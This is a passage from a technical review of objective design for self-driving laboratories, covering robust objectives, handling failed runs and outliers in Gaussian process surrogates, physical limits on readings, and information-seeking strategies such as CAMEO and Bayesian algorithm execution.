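s = min(w₁y₁, w₂y₂).

Let v be the α-quantile of s. The score is at least v exactly when y₁ ≥ v/w₁ and y₂ ≥ v/w₂, so a condition meets both thresholds with probability α. For example, if both weights are 0.5 and the score reaches 0.3 in 90% of runs, both objectives reach 0.6 in those runs. Other weights give other guarantees, which together cover the whole robust front under mild assumptions. The software draws new random weights each turn and optimizes the quantile of a single score.

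One simulated task was to design a light disc brake with a short stopping time, given manufacturing errors of up to 5% of each setting's range. A design that ignored these errors met the specification in 58.2% of simulated brakes, while a robust design met its specification in 95.3%. The errors had little effect on mass or stopping time. The first design often failed because it was close to the edge of the permitted region, as optimized designs often are, so small errors could move it outside.

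Daulton and colleagues also simulated penicillin production with seven uncertain starting conditions and three objectives. Their method did far better there than the alternatives, including one that optimized averages. These tests all assume that the software can evaluate a design without errors in its settings and that the distribution of later errors is known. A laboratory with a poorly characterized dispenser would have to measure that distribution first.

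### Repeats and coating defects in Polybot

Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, makes films of PEDOT:PSS, a conductive polymer. In *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers* (2025), Wang, Kim and colleagues wanted films with high conductivity and few coating defects. Both are sensitive to the recipe, and conductivity readings are especially uncertain on uneven films.

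The robot varied seven settings, including additives, coating speed and temperature, which gave 933,120 possible combinations. It measured each film at eight places, dropped outliers and averaged the rest. It also ran two to four trials of each sample, and statistical tests determined which two trials the algorithm used.

These repeats make the data more reliable, but they don't reward recipes that work consistently. If two trials agree and two fail, a rule that keeps only the two that agree can give the recipe the same score as a recipe that works every time. A laboratory that wants consistency should also record the share of failed trials and include it in the objective.

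Defects did affect which conditions the robot tried. A camera estimated how much of the surface the film covered, and a separate model predicted coverage for untried conditions. The software ranked candidates by expected improvement in conductivity and went down the list, accepting each with a probability that rose with its predicted coverage, from 10% up to 90%. If the probability equals the predicted coverage within those limits, and the top two candidates have predicted coverages of 20% and 95%, the robot runs the second one 72% of the time. The search therefore accounts for bare patches, which could be ignored in the palladium campaigns, without needing a weight between coverage and conductivity.

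After 30 initial samples and 45 chosen by the algorithm, Wang and colleagues adapted one of the three best recipes to make a film of 100 square centimetres. The film covered the surface completely and had an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, among the highest reported for this polymer. They rinsed it with solvent two extra times, so the robot's recipe alone doesn't account for that conductivity. But the recipe worked on a larger area and on glass instead of silicon, which is better evidence of robustness than close agreement between repeats on the same machine.

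### Choosing how long to measure

Some noise depends on how long the instrument measures. Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Measurements with noise*, made the measurement time t another setting for the optimizer to choose. They modelled the noise as

noise(t) = A₁/√t + A₀,

where A₀ is the part that a longer measurement can't remove. If the objective rewards only low noise, the software will generally choose the longest time available. They therefore added a cost for time:

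R = −at² − b × noise(t).

Setting the slope of R to zero gives the best time, t = (bA₁/4a)^(2/5). The simulation uses a = 0.1, b = 2 and A₁ = 2, so the best time is about 2.5 units. Doubling b, the importance of noise, lengthens the best time by only 32%. A₀ doesn't appear in the result because measuring for longer doesn't change it.

On a real microscope that maps how a crystal deforms under a voltage, the software settled on 0.41 seconds per measurement after 11 steps, while also choosing where to measure. That time is best only for the chosen a and b, which again set how much of one goal to trade for another. The method also deals only with noise in the reading, so even a very precise measurement of recipe A would not show what happens when the heater misses its target temperature.

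### One recipe for many substrates or machines

Chemists often want conditions that work for many starting materials, or substrates, and not just for the one used in the campaign. The protein campaign by Smith and colleagues showed the risk of scoring on a single case. An objective for generality averages over a panel of N substrates:

G(c) = (y₁(c) + y₂(c) + … + y_N(c)) / N,

where yⱼ(c) is the yield of substrate j under conditions c.

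An average yield can hide a failure on one substrate. Conditions that yield 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% on four substrates average 70%, while conditions that yield 68% on all four average 68%. A chemist who needs the fourth product would much prefer the second set, which would win if conditions were scored by their lowest yield or by the number of substrates above 50%. The choice of substrates matters as much as the scoring formula, because three similar, easy substrates can outweigh a difficult one. Testing every substrate also multiplies the number of reactions by the number of substrates, unless a surrogate model predicts some of the results.

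Averaging across cases is the wrong approach when the user knows which case applies and can adjust for it. Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (*Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems*, 2025) studied three 3D printers of the same model with close serial numbers. In earlier work, the weight of printed parts had varied by up to 3% within one printer and up to 11% between printers. The objective was to match the expected weight by adjusting layer height and plastic flow.

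When Schenk and colleagues optimized the average over three printers, individual printers stayed off target, but separate campaigns brought each one close to the target. If one printer makes parts too light and another makes them too heavy at the same settings, no shared recipe can correct both. They recommend comparing the machines' distributions and pooling the machines only if the distributions overlap strongly. Separate campaigns become impractical for a large fleet, and each machine needs recalibrating as it ages. With substrates, however, nobody can tune a recipe in advance for a molecule that a chemist hasn't chosen yet.

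### The price of robustness

Choosing B over A gives up 10 percentage points of yield whenever the heater is accurate, which is worthwhile only if the estimate of the heater's errors is roughly right. Underestimating the error leads to a recipe that tolerates too little variation, and overestimating it gives up performance for unneeded protection. In the chromatograph example, the best volume for the sample loop was about 0.04 mL for an assumed error of 10%, 0.06 mL for 20% and 0.08 mL for 30%. The best tubing volume, by contrast, was about 0.3 mL in all three cases, so a wrong estimate would have made the forecast inaccurate without changing the volume chosen.

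Robust campaigns can also take many more experiments. When Aldeghi and colleagues added errors to all six settings and kept the stricter confidence requirement, the three optimizers needed about 100 to 200 experiments on average to reach an area of 1,000. Even after 200 experiments, the final settings truly met the minimum in only 78% of campaigns with the best optimizer and 42% with Gryffin.

Better equipment may be the cheaper solution. Aldeghi and colleagues stress that Golem does not replace a precise protocol, which allows faster optimization and better average results. With a heater that always held its set temperature, recipe A would deliver its full 95%, 11.5 percentage points more than recipe B averages with the current heater.

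## Failed runs, outliers and implausible readings

A robust objective still needs every run to return a usable number. Sometimes a film doesn't form, so there is nothing to measure. A bubble can also cross the light beam, making the instrument report a number that has little to do with the sample. Other readings are correct but far from what anyone expected.

Failed runs and unusual readings affect a Gaussian process surrogate differently. If the software drops a failed run, the surrogate doesn't change, and the acquisition function may choose the same condition again. A faulty reading pulls the predictions for nearby conditions towards it, in proportion to the error and without limit. A correct but surprising reading has the same effect, because the surrogate receives only the number. A 95% yield changes the surrogate in the same way whether the recipe is excellent or the detector is miscalibrated.

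Discarding a failed run makes sense if something unrelated to the conditions, such as a power cut, caused the failure. Repeating it helps when failures are random. If 20% of runs fail by chance, a sound recipe fails twice in a row only 4% of the time, but a film that can't form at 900 °C will fail every time. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures* (2025) notes that earlier rules of thumb for random failures have no theoretical guarantees and sometimes work badly. It gives the first algorithm for this problem whose average shortfall from the best condition provably shrinks towards zero. The other options are to give the failure a penalty score or to model where failures happen.

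### A penalty of −1000

Bonke, Trezza and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Variable Multi-Metric Optimization of Self-Assembled Photocatalytic CO2 Reduction Performance Using Machine Learning*, used light to turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They varied the concentrations of five ingredients, including a catalyst and a light-absorbing dye, and in one version maximized

score = 0.4 ln(quantum yield) + 0.4 ln(catalyst turnover) + 0.2 ln(dye turnover).

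The quantum yield is the percentage of photons that produce carbon monoxide, and the two turnovers are the number of carbon monoxide molecules made per minute by one molecule of catalyst and by one molecule of dye. If a mixture makes no carbon monoxide, all three are zero and the score is minus infinity. The optimization software can't use that value, so the team replaced it with −1000.

On this scale, the best recipe scored about 0.7 higher than the starting recipe. If the starting recipe had made a single molecule of carbon monoxide, its score would have fallen by only about 40. A score of −1000 is therefore far below anything the experiment could measure.

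One way an extreme score can damage a surrogate is through rescaling. Many programs divide the scores by their standard deviation before fitting. Suppose 19 scores are close to −2.5 and a twentieth is −1000. The standard deviation is then about 223, so an improvement of 0.7 shrinks to 0.003 on the new scale, and the differences between good and mediocre recipes almost disappear.

A smooth surrogate can also overshoot. One common kernel has a correlation of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. If a failed condition is scored −1000 and its neighbour at a distance of 1 scores 0, a surrogate with this kernel predicts +368 one step beyond the neighbour, where there are no data, because it continues the steep rise between the two points. With a penalty of −3, it predicts +1.1.

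The campaign still found a recipe with 3.8 times the quantum yield and 47% more catalyst turnover in the eighth of ten rounds. Bonke and colleagues didn't compare penalties, so nobody knows whether a milder one would have found it sooner. When they later fitted a different model to find out which ingredients mattered most, they treated the −1000 points as outliers.

The detection limit gives a more natural penalty. If the instrument can detect as little as a thousandth of what the starting recipe makes, an undetectable yield would score about 7 below that recipe. That score is still clearly bad, but it leaves the other scores distinguishable.

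### The worst score so far

Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, give each failed run the lowest score of any successful run so far. They grew films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide, and scored each film by its resistivity at room temperature divided by its resistivity at 4 kelvin, a ratio that is higher for purer films. One of the first five runs didn't produce the material. The other four scored between 13.1 and 33.4, so the failed run received 13.1. After 35 runs the best film reached 80.1, the highest value reported for strontium ruthenate films under tension.

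The rule let the team search wide ranges of three settings. In an earlier study they had varied one setting at a time and stayed within the range known to produce the material, but that range might not have included the best conditions.

They also compared the worst-score rule with fixed penalties of 0 and −1 on two simulated surfaces. A penalty of 0 gave faster early progress on the first surface, and −1 gave faster early progress on the second. The worst-score rule made quick early progress on both without tuning, although the −1 penalty reached a better final result on the first surface.

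The size of this penalty depends on which results happen to come first. If the first three yields are 80%, 82% and 85%, a failure counts as 80%, which hardly discourages the optimizer from trying similar conditions. The penalty can also lower the predictions too much for workable conditions next to the failure. This matters when the best condition is close to the edge of the workable region, as when a film improves with temperature until it decomposes. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* examined many real-world benchmark problems and found the optimum on that edge in all of them. By contrast, the guarantees in *Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds* (2023) assume that the optimum lies inside the region.

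### Learning where experiments fail

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. An ordinary surrogate trained only on the successful runs predicts the score, and a classifier trained on all the runs predicts the probability P that a condition will work. The software can then multiply the acquisition value by P, as Gelbart and colleagues did for measured constraints, or exclude every condition whose P is below a threshold.

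Multiplying by P can keep the optimizer in places where success is almost certain. Hickman and colleagues therefore usually cap P at 0.5, which gives the same weight to all conditions that are more likely to succeed than fail. For example, a promising condition might have an acquisition value of 2 and a P of 0.3, and a safer one a value of 1 and a P of 0.9. Without the cap, the safer condition scores higher (0.9 against 0.6). With the cap, its score falls to 0.5, so the promising condition ranks first.

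They compared 11 strategies in simulated campaigns, running each 100 times. The table shows three of the strategies. The first two columns show results averaged over four surfaces with continuous settings.

| | Average rank (1 is best) | Failed runs | Share of perovskites tested before success | Share of drug candidates tested before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore failures | 8.7 | 83% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
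| Worst score so far | 6.6 | 7% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Exclude conditions with P below 0.5 | 4.4 | 20% | 4.1% | 10.9% |

Ignoring failures worked very badly with continuous settings, because a failure didn't change the surrogate and the software kept proposing the same failed condition. The worst-score rule had the fewest failures but found good conditions more slowly, partly because its penalties also lowered the predicted scores of nearby optima.

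The other two tests used lists of candidates, where the software never repeats a choice. Only 111 of the 1,276 perovskites were stable, and in that test the classifier and the worst-score rule did about equally well. Of the 270 drug candidates, chemists had failed to make about a quarter of those they had tried. The software found the best drug candidate soonest when it ignored failures, although a third of its attempts failed. When most candidates work and a failure wastes little time or material, avoiding failures can slow the search more than the failures themselves would.

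### Unprintable designs in Boston

The mechanics laboratory at Boston University dealt with failures on a much larger scale. In *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024), five 3D printers made plastic shells, and a robot weighed each one and crushed it in a testing machine. The score was energy-absorbing efficiency, the energy a shell absorbed below a chosen stress as a fraction of what an ideal absorber would absorb.

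Some designs printed so badly that they had hardly any structure, for example because of large overhangs. If the machine could still crush the shell, the software used its measured efficiency, which was low and so steered the search elsewhere without a special penalty. If the machine couldn't test the shell, the software marked the design as unprintable and avoided similar ones. People confirmed both kinds of result later, without stopping the robot.

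Of 25,387 experiments, 13,250 (52%) gave valid data. The rest helped to show which designs the printers could make, although the design wasn't always the cause of the failure. After more than 15,000 experiments, the team noticed that many shells made of stiff plastic had the right mass but the wrong height. The printers had used the right amount of material, so something must have deformed the shells afterwards. The cause was the heated print bed, which made the shells easier to remove but left them soft enough for the robot to bend.

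The team then let these shells cool before removing them, and the best efficiency rose from 60% to 68% in a series of jumps. Using a single "failed" label for every kind of failure could have led the optimizer to avoid the class of materials that later produced the record. Knowing which check had failed made the fault easier to find, just as OPERA's separate physical readings did.

### Surrogates that tolerate faulty readings

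A faulty reading that passes every check is used to fit the surrogate like any other reading. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) prove that its effect on an ordinary Gaussian process, measured by how far the whole set of predictions moves, grows with the square of the error. Robust surrogates limit this effect.

The oldest approach models measurement noise with a Student-t distribution instead of a normal distribution, which makes large errors less improbable. Fitting a surrogate means finding a curve that makes the readings probable. Under a normal distribution, a reading 10 standard deviations from the curve lowers the log-probability by 50, so the fitted curve bends toward the reading to reduce that penalty. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the penalty is only about 8, and the curve can stay far from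 the reading. However, the exact formulas for the predictions no longer apply, so the software has to use slower approximations.

Altamirano and colleagues keep the exact formulas and give each reading its own noise variance,

s² × (1 + (y − m)² / c²),

where m is the score that the surrogate expects before seeing any data. The threshold c is, by default, the distance from m within which 95% of the readings fall. A reading at distance c gets twice the usual noise variance, and one at distance 4c gets 17 times as much. The method also makes a small correction to the reading itself.

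Relevance pursuit, from Ament, Santorella and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Gaussian Processes via Relevance Pursuit*, instead compares each reading with the others:

1. The software fits an ordinary Gaussian process.
2. It predicts each reading from all the others. If the squared error is larger than the variance of that prediction, the difference is the extra noise variance that would best explain the reading.
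3. It assigns extra variance to the readings where this improves the fit most, either one at a time or in small groups.
4. It refits the model and repeats the process, keeping a copy of each version.
5. It selects the version with the best balance between a good fit and a small number of suspected outliers.

The software never deletes a reading, so one that looked wrong at first can regain influence after the model discounts others. This method can also find wrong values within the normal range, such as a mediocre score in a region where all the other scores are excellent.

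An example shows the benefit and the danger. Suppose measurements are scaled so that the surrogate's prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first case, four runs at one condition read 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and, because of a fault, 4. In the second, a single run at an isolated condition correctly reads 4. The table gives the prediction for the condition in each case, with c = 1 and without the small correction.

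| | Faulty reading, true value 0.5 | Correct reading, true value 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 1.36 | 3.85 |
| Student-t noise (most probable value) | 0.51 | 3.86 |
| Altamirano's weights | 0.57 | 2.38 |
| Relevance pursuit, if it flags the 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All three robust methods nearly eliminate the fault. But two of them can suppress a real discovery, and relevance pursuit can almost erase it. If two repeats of the isolated run also read 4, the prediction with Altamirano's weights rises to 3.26, and flagging the readings no longer benefits relevance pursuit.

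Altamirano and colleagues tested their method on data sets in which they had corrupted 10% of the readings. When every corruption lowered the reading, the average error on an artificial data set was 1.14 for the ordinary process, 1.06 with Student-t noise and 0.63 with their weights. When corruptions went in both directions, Student-t noise often did best, but it took 34 seconds to train on one data set, compared with 4.6 for their method. In simulated optimization with a 20% chance of a corrupted reading, their method beat the ordinary process. Student-t noise did as well as their method but took far longer.

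Their weights depend heavily on m. In stock prices from a day when a false news report caused a brief crash, the method correctly gave little weight to the crash, but it also gave little weight to ordinary prices from early that morning because they were far from the day's average. This is a serious weakness in an optimization campaign, which looks for scores far above the average. A better estimate of m helps. In *Robust and Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2025) have an expert identify some of the outliers and suggest corrected values, which the software uses to estimate m. Their method also handles large data sets, where the usual approximations can worsen the effect of outliers.

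Ament and colleagues report that relevance pursuit compares well with the alternatives in prediction and optimization, and the software library BoTorch implements it. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2025) deals with surrogates that predict several properties together. Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling*, estimate the contamination of each reading separately. The method's predictions were competitive with those of other robust methods and in several cases better.

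All these methods look for readings that don't fit the rest. If an artefact inflates every score in a region, the false readings are consistent with each other, and a robust surrogate is unlikely to treat them as outliers.

### Limits set by physics

Some readings and predictions are impossible whatever their neighbours look like. An efficiency must lie between 0 and 1, but a Gaussian process can predict 1.1. Snapp and Brown suggest modelling a transformed score instead,

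y′ = arctanh(2y − 1),

which is half the logarithm of y/(1 − y). Any prediction of y′ converts back to an efficiency between 0 and 1.

The transformation also stretches the scale near the limits. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.10 to y′, while a rise from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 0.92. This suits a campaign in which the last few percentage points are the hardest to gain, but it magnifies noise. An error of one point has about 13 times as much effect at 0.98 as at 0.50.

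An efficiency of exactly 0 becomes minus infinity, the same problem Bonke and colleagues had with zero yield. A reading of 1.04 from a badly calibrated instrument has no transformed value. Replacing such readings with 0.999 gives y′ = 3.5, and replacing them with 0.9999 gives 4.6, so the laboratory again has to choose how extreme a value to allow.

Mass balance is another check. Suppose a chromatograph reports a 92% yield and 15% unreacted starting material, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The total of 107% is about 2.5 standard deviations above 100%, so at least one calibration is worth checking. If the total is 75%, the yield may still be correct, because the missing material may have evaporated or turned into a by-product that the detector can't register. The Boston laboratory's scale provided a similar check by showing whether each printer had used the right amount of plastic.

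Physical knowledge can also guide the choice of experiments without changing any data. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected improvement by a weight based on what is known about crystal growth (*Physics-informed acquisition weighting for stoichiometry-constrained Bayesian optimization of oxide thin-film growth*). If the weight is wrong, the optimizer may avoid good conditions, but the measurements remain intact for later analysis.

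### A beam that leaves the camera's view

Suppose physicists adjust magnets to make a particle beam as narrow as possible, and a camera measures the beam's width from the light it produces on a screen. The magnets also move the beam sideways. If part of the beam leaves the camera's view, the camera measures only the visible part, which is narrower than the whole. The table shows this for a bell-shaped beam with a true width (standard deviation) of 1 mm.

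| Centre of the beam | Light in view | Apparent width |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the frame | 100% | 1.00 mm |
| On the edge | 50% | 0.60 mm |
| 1 mm outside | 16% | 0.45 mm |
| 2 mm outside | 2% | 0.34 mm |

An optimizer that minimizes a beam's apparent width on a camera would steer the beam out of view. If the software reports a width of zero when it finds no light, a beam that misses the camera completely gets the best possible score.

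One remedy is to draw a box around the visible spot, extending two apparent widths either side of its centre, and penalise any part of the box that lies outside the frame. But the visible spot shrinks as the beam leaves the frame, so the overhang does too. It falls from 0.41 mm when the beam's centre is on the edge to 0.30 mm when the centre is 2 mm outside, while the false improvement in width rises from 0.40 to 0.66 mm. A penalty equal to the overhang would therefore be just large enough at the edge and much too small further out.

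The amount of light is a better guide. If another instrument measures the beam's charge, the software can calculate how much light to expect and treat the run as failed when the camera records less than, say, 90% of it. The absorbance gate for silver nanoparticles used signal strength in a similar way. Such a rule tests whether the measurement worked, not whether the score is believable, so it doesn't reject an unexpectedly narrow beam that is fully in view.

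### When the surprising reading is right

Snapp and Brown warn against software that rejects outliers automatically. If good designs are rare, the best one will probably look like an outlier. They find it easier to justify excluding data based on the conditions tested than based on the score, and they recommend using all available evidence to judge whether a run went properly.

Their own laboratory's campaign illustrates the risk. The highest energy-absorbing efficiency known beforehand was 71.8%, for balsa wood. Rejecting every reading above that value would have discarded the main discovery, a plastic shell that reached 75.2%, while a cutoff of 100% would have kept it. The surrogate also underestimated the scores of the best designs, so a large gap between reading and prediction would have been a poor reason for rejection.

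Repeating a suspicious reading before rejecting it avoids much of this danger. When Snapp and colleagues retested the record design, it averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The first reading had been partly luck, but the design still beat balsa. Another design had a slightly higher average, 73.3%, although its best single reading was lower.

Repeating only suspicious readings takes few extra runs. At Boston's usual pace of 50 experiments a day, repeating 5% of them would add two or three runs a day. If random faults affect 5% of runs, the chance that a reading and its repeat are both faulty is 0.25%. But a miscalibrated detector will give the same false value again, so an important result also needs to be measured with a different instrument.

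A falsely low reading can hide a good recipe, because the optimizer then avoids the area and may never collect the data that would expose the mistake. Runs that score far lower than predicted are therefore worth repeating too, especially when nearby conditions have scored well.

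## Seeking information instead of the best result

The objectives described so far rate an experiment by how good its result is. But researchers may want to know where a material changes its crystal structure, or why a dye fades in sunlight, and a poor result can help answer such questions. King lists learning a predictive model among the typical goals of self-driving laboratories, alongside optimization. The objective then has to quantify how much researchers are likely to learn from an experiment.

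### Entropy and expected information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If several explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them is 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the average amount by which its result will lower the entropy:

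EIG(x) = H(now) − E[H(after the result of x)].

Suppose a reaction stalls at an 80% yield after an hour. The chemists think it equally likely that the catalyst has stopped working or that the product now decomposes as fast as it forms. Their yield readings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Next experiment | Yield if the catalyst has died | Yield if the product decomposes | Average yield | Expected information gain |
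|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the one-hour recipe | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Add fresh catalyst, wait 20 minutes | 83% | 73% | 78% | 0.49 bits |
| Add fresh catalyst, wait three hours | 95% | 45% | 70% | 1.00 bits |

The repeat has the best expected yield but can't reveal the cause, because both explanations predict the same result. The three-hour run would show almost conclusively which explanation is right, although its expected yield is the worst.

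The answer can also raise later yields. If the catalyst had died, the chemists can switch to the 95% recipe. Otherwise, they return to the old one. Over ten runs, repeating the old recipe averages 80%, while one three-hour test followed by nine runs of whichever recipe is better averages about 86%. With only two runs, the test would lower the average slightly.

### Four things to learn

A Gaussian process describes a family of possible curves rather than two explanations, so researchers have to decide what they want to know about the curve.

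| Aim | Where the next experiment goes | Main risk of waste |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty everywhere | Where a reading would most improve the predictions overall | Precise predictions for conditions nobody will use |
| Map boundaries between phases | Where the measurements change sharply | Fine detail at boundaries that don't matter |
| Find all conditions that meet a specification | Where a reading would help to decide which conditions qualify | Little knowledge of anything outside the specification |
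| Seek novelty | Where the result may differ from all earlier ones | Artefacts and useless oddities |

The simplest way to reduce uncertainty everywhere is to measure where the surrogate's standard deviation is largest. This often sends experiments to the edges of the range, where a reading improves the predictions for fewer neighbouring conditions. *AI-driven robotic crystal explorer for rapid polymorph identification* describes a robot that instead chose solvent blends to minimize the total variance over the range. It searched for polymorphs, different crystal forms of the same compound, and had a separate surrogate for each form. Each batch took 12 hours to crystallize, so a poor choice of blend wasted a lot of time.

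### CAMEO maps phases before it optimizes

Many properties change abruptly where one crystal structure, or phase, gives way to another. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, therefore built CAMEO, a system that learns the phase map first. They used it to look for a better phase-change memory material, a compound that laser pulses switch between a crystalline and a disordered state. They wanted the largest difference in optical bandgap between the two states, because a larger difference makes the states easier to tell apart with light. The candidates were 177 spots on a wafer, each with a different mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

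CAMEO works as follows:

1. It links each spot to its neighbours in composition and groups the measured spots into phases by their X-ray patterns.
2. For each unmeasured spot, it calculates the probability of belonging to each phase.
3. It measures the spot that should remove the most labelling errors from the whole map. This rule resembles information gain but counts expected errors instead of bits.
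4. It compares the new map with the one from four turns earlier. Once their similarity reaches 80%, on an index based on which pairs of spots share a phase, the mapping stops.
5. It fits a separate Gaussian process to the bandgap difference in each phase, picks the phase with the highest predicted value, and searches there.

The separate models let the property jump at a boundary, which a single smooth surrogate would blur. In step 5 the software maximizes

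μ(x) + βσ(x) + γd(x),

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest phase boundary. Kusne and colleagues write that the search gave more importance to spots near a boundary. By their own sign convention, however, the value they used, γ = 10, favours the centre of a phase, so the effect of this term is unclear.

The live campaign found the best spot after 19 turns and about 10 hours, compared with 90 hours for measuring all 177 spots. A person worked out the bandgap difference at each turn, which could take 20 minutes. The material at the best spot, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, had a difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for the well-known Ge₂Sb₂Te₅. It lay on a phase boundary and consisted of two phases intergrown at the nanometre scale. A switching device made from it had up to 50% more distinguishable states than one made from Ge₂Sb₂Te₅.

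Kusne and colleagues then ran 100 simulated campaigns on the complete data. CAMEO's average lead over a standard upper-confidence-bound search reached about 35 turns. But about 25 of those turns came from optical spectra, which the team had recorded for every spot beforehand and used to strengthen the links between similar spots. The remaining ten or so better reflect the benefit of mapping phases and modelling each one separately. In 31% of the simulations, CAMEO came within 1% of the best value in its first 20 turns, compared with 10% for the standard search. The live run was therefore either somewhat lucky or helped by starting at the centre of the composition range.

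The stopping rule in step 4 tests whether the map has stopped changing, but a stable map can still be wrong. For example, it could be missing a small phase that no measurement has sampled.

### When there is no obvious number to maximize

CAMEO still needed a property for its second stage. Visitors to a synchrotron often just want to understand a set of samples, and each measurement is a whole spectrum or diffraction pattern. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, asked staff and users at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US how they choose measurements. They turned the answers into a score for each sample already measured:

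U(xᵢ) = Σⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) × exp(−h(xᵢ, xⱼ)² / 2h_min²).

Here g is the difference between two spectra, h is the distance between the conditions that produced them, and h_min is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest measured neighbour. The score is high where nearby conditions give different spectra.

Suppose four samples lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a composition line. The first two share one spectrum, the last two share another, and the difference between the two spectra is 1. The scores are 0.15, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.15, so a surrogate trained on them directs the next measurement towards the boundary between positions 1 and 2. As measurements accumulate there, h_min shrinks, which keeps the software from scoring a densely sampled area too highly.

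In two simulated phase-mapping tasks, the method reconstructed the map with about a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid of the same size. It did less well on barium titanate, which changes structure several times as it warms. These transitions are so subtle that comparing raw X-ray patterns gave no advantage over a grid. Comparing the patterns with a neural network trained to recognize the phases did concentrate the measurements at the transitions, but a grid still reconstructed the proportions of each phase as well or better, because those proportions changed gradually. The method is therefore most useful for mapping sharp boundaries.

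The software is a single agent, although Carbone and colleagues suggest combining it with others that seek novelty or optimize a property.

A surrogate that predicts the whole spectrum can serve both mapping and optimization. *Autonomous Phase Mapping of Gold Nanoparticles Synthesis with Differentiable Models* (2025) describes a surrogate that predicts the absorption spectrum of gold nanoparticles from their recipe. Experiments stop when the model is accurate enough on test data. The researchers then use it to map which recipes give which kinds of particle, and to find a recipe for a target spectrum. The ambiguity of absorption spectra affects both uses. For example, a region of the map with one kind of spectrum may contain several kinds of particle.

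### Finding every condition that qualifies

A chemist who wants titanium dioxide particles in six sizes needs to find conditions that produce those sizes, not a single best result or a map of all possible results. *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution* (Chitturi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) lets researchers state such a goal as a filter, a few lines of code that would pick out the right conditions if all the results were known. Here the filter keeps conditions that give a radius within 0.5 nanometres of 6.5, 10, 15, 17.5, 20 or 30, with a spread in size below 5%. The resulting list of conditions also provides alternatives in case a material later degrades or proves toxic.

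Nobody knows all the results, so the software runs the filter on the surrogate's predictions. Its InfoBAX version draws several plausible curves from the Gaussian process and filters each one. Curve j gives a list Tⱼ of qualifying conditions with their predicted results. For a single property, the acquisition function is

InfoBAX(x) = H[y | x, D] − (1/n) Σⱼ H[y | x, D ∪ Tⱼ],

where D is the data so far and n is the number of curves, 15 in these tests. The first term is the uncertainty of a reading at x. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the software already knew the results on one of the lists. The difference is large for conditions that are uncertain and closely related to ones that may qualify.

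MeanBAX is simpler. It keeps the conditions whose average prediction meets the specification and measures the one with the least certain prediction. Suppose the specification is a yield of at least 70%, and two conditions remain. If both have an average predicted yield of at least 70%, MeanBAX measures the less certain one.

| | Condition P | Condition Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 68% | 30% |
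| Standard deviation | 4 points | 12 points |
| Chance of qualifying | 31% | 0.04% |
| Entropy of "does it qualify?" | 0.89 bits | 0.005 bits |

A rule that reduces uncertainty everywhere would measure Q, even though Q almost certainly fails. MeanBAX would skip P because 68% is below the limit. InfoBAX can choose P because P qualifies on almost a third of the plausible curves.

Chitturi and colleagues compared the methods on stored data, running each 20 times from 10 random starting points. One data set held 1,997 particle recipes, with results calculated from a model fitted to experiments. The other held magnetic measurements of 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. On both data sets, their methods found more qualifying conditions than random choice, uncertainty sampling or expected hypervolume improvement did. Expected hypervolume improvement did poorly on the alloys because it searches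 for a different set, the Pareto front.

At predicting which conditions qualify, uncertainty sampling did about as well as the BAX methods on the particles, whose properties vary smoothly with the recipe, but worse on the alloys. MeanBAX usually found more qualifying conditions early on, and InfoBAX found more later. SwitchBAX, which uses MeanBAX until no unmeasured condition passes the filter and then uses InfoBAX, did well throughout. These tests used known results, so they don't show how well the methods work when runs fail or equipment drifts.

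Information gain also takes a lot of computation. For goals that amount to finding a set of conditions, Cheng, Desautels and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Bayesian Algorithm Execution via Posterior Sampling*, offer a rule that uses sampled curves directly and needs less computation.

### Distinct spectra first, targets later

Researchers need to know what they are looking for to use a filter. Jiang and colleagues began without a target for their robot in Glasgow, which makes gold nanoparticles. They assumed that searching for different absorption spectra would also produce particles of different shapes.

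The software divided the wavelength range into intervals and assigned each sample to a class by the position and number of its peaks. Within each class it kept the sample with the highest fitness score, which was higher for prominent, narrow peaks. It then altered and combined the recipes of these samples to make new ones, and added some random recipes. Because the software compared samples only within their class, it could keep a fairly good sample with an unusual peak as well as excellent samples of a common type. In a simulation, this method found all the classes after 78 steps, while random search had not found them all after 200.

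The robot explored three sets of recipes, with particles from one set serving as seeds for the next. After about 1,000 experiments and a check by electron microscope, the team had identified five categories of particle: spheres, rods, stars, bicones and rounded polyhedra.

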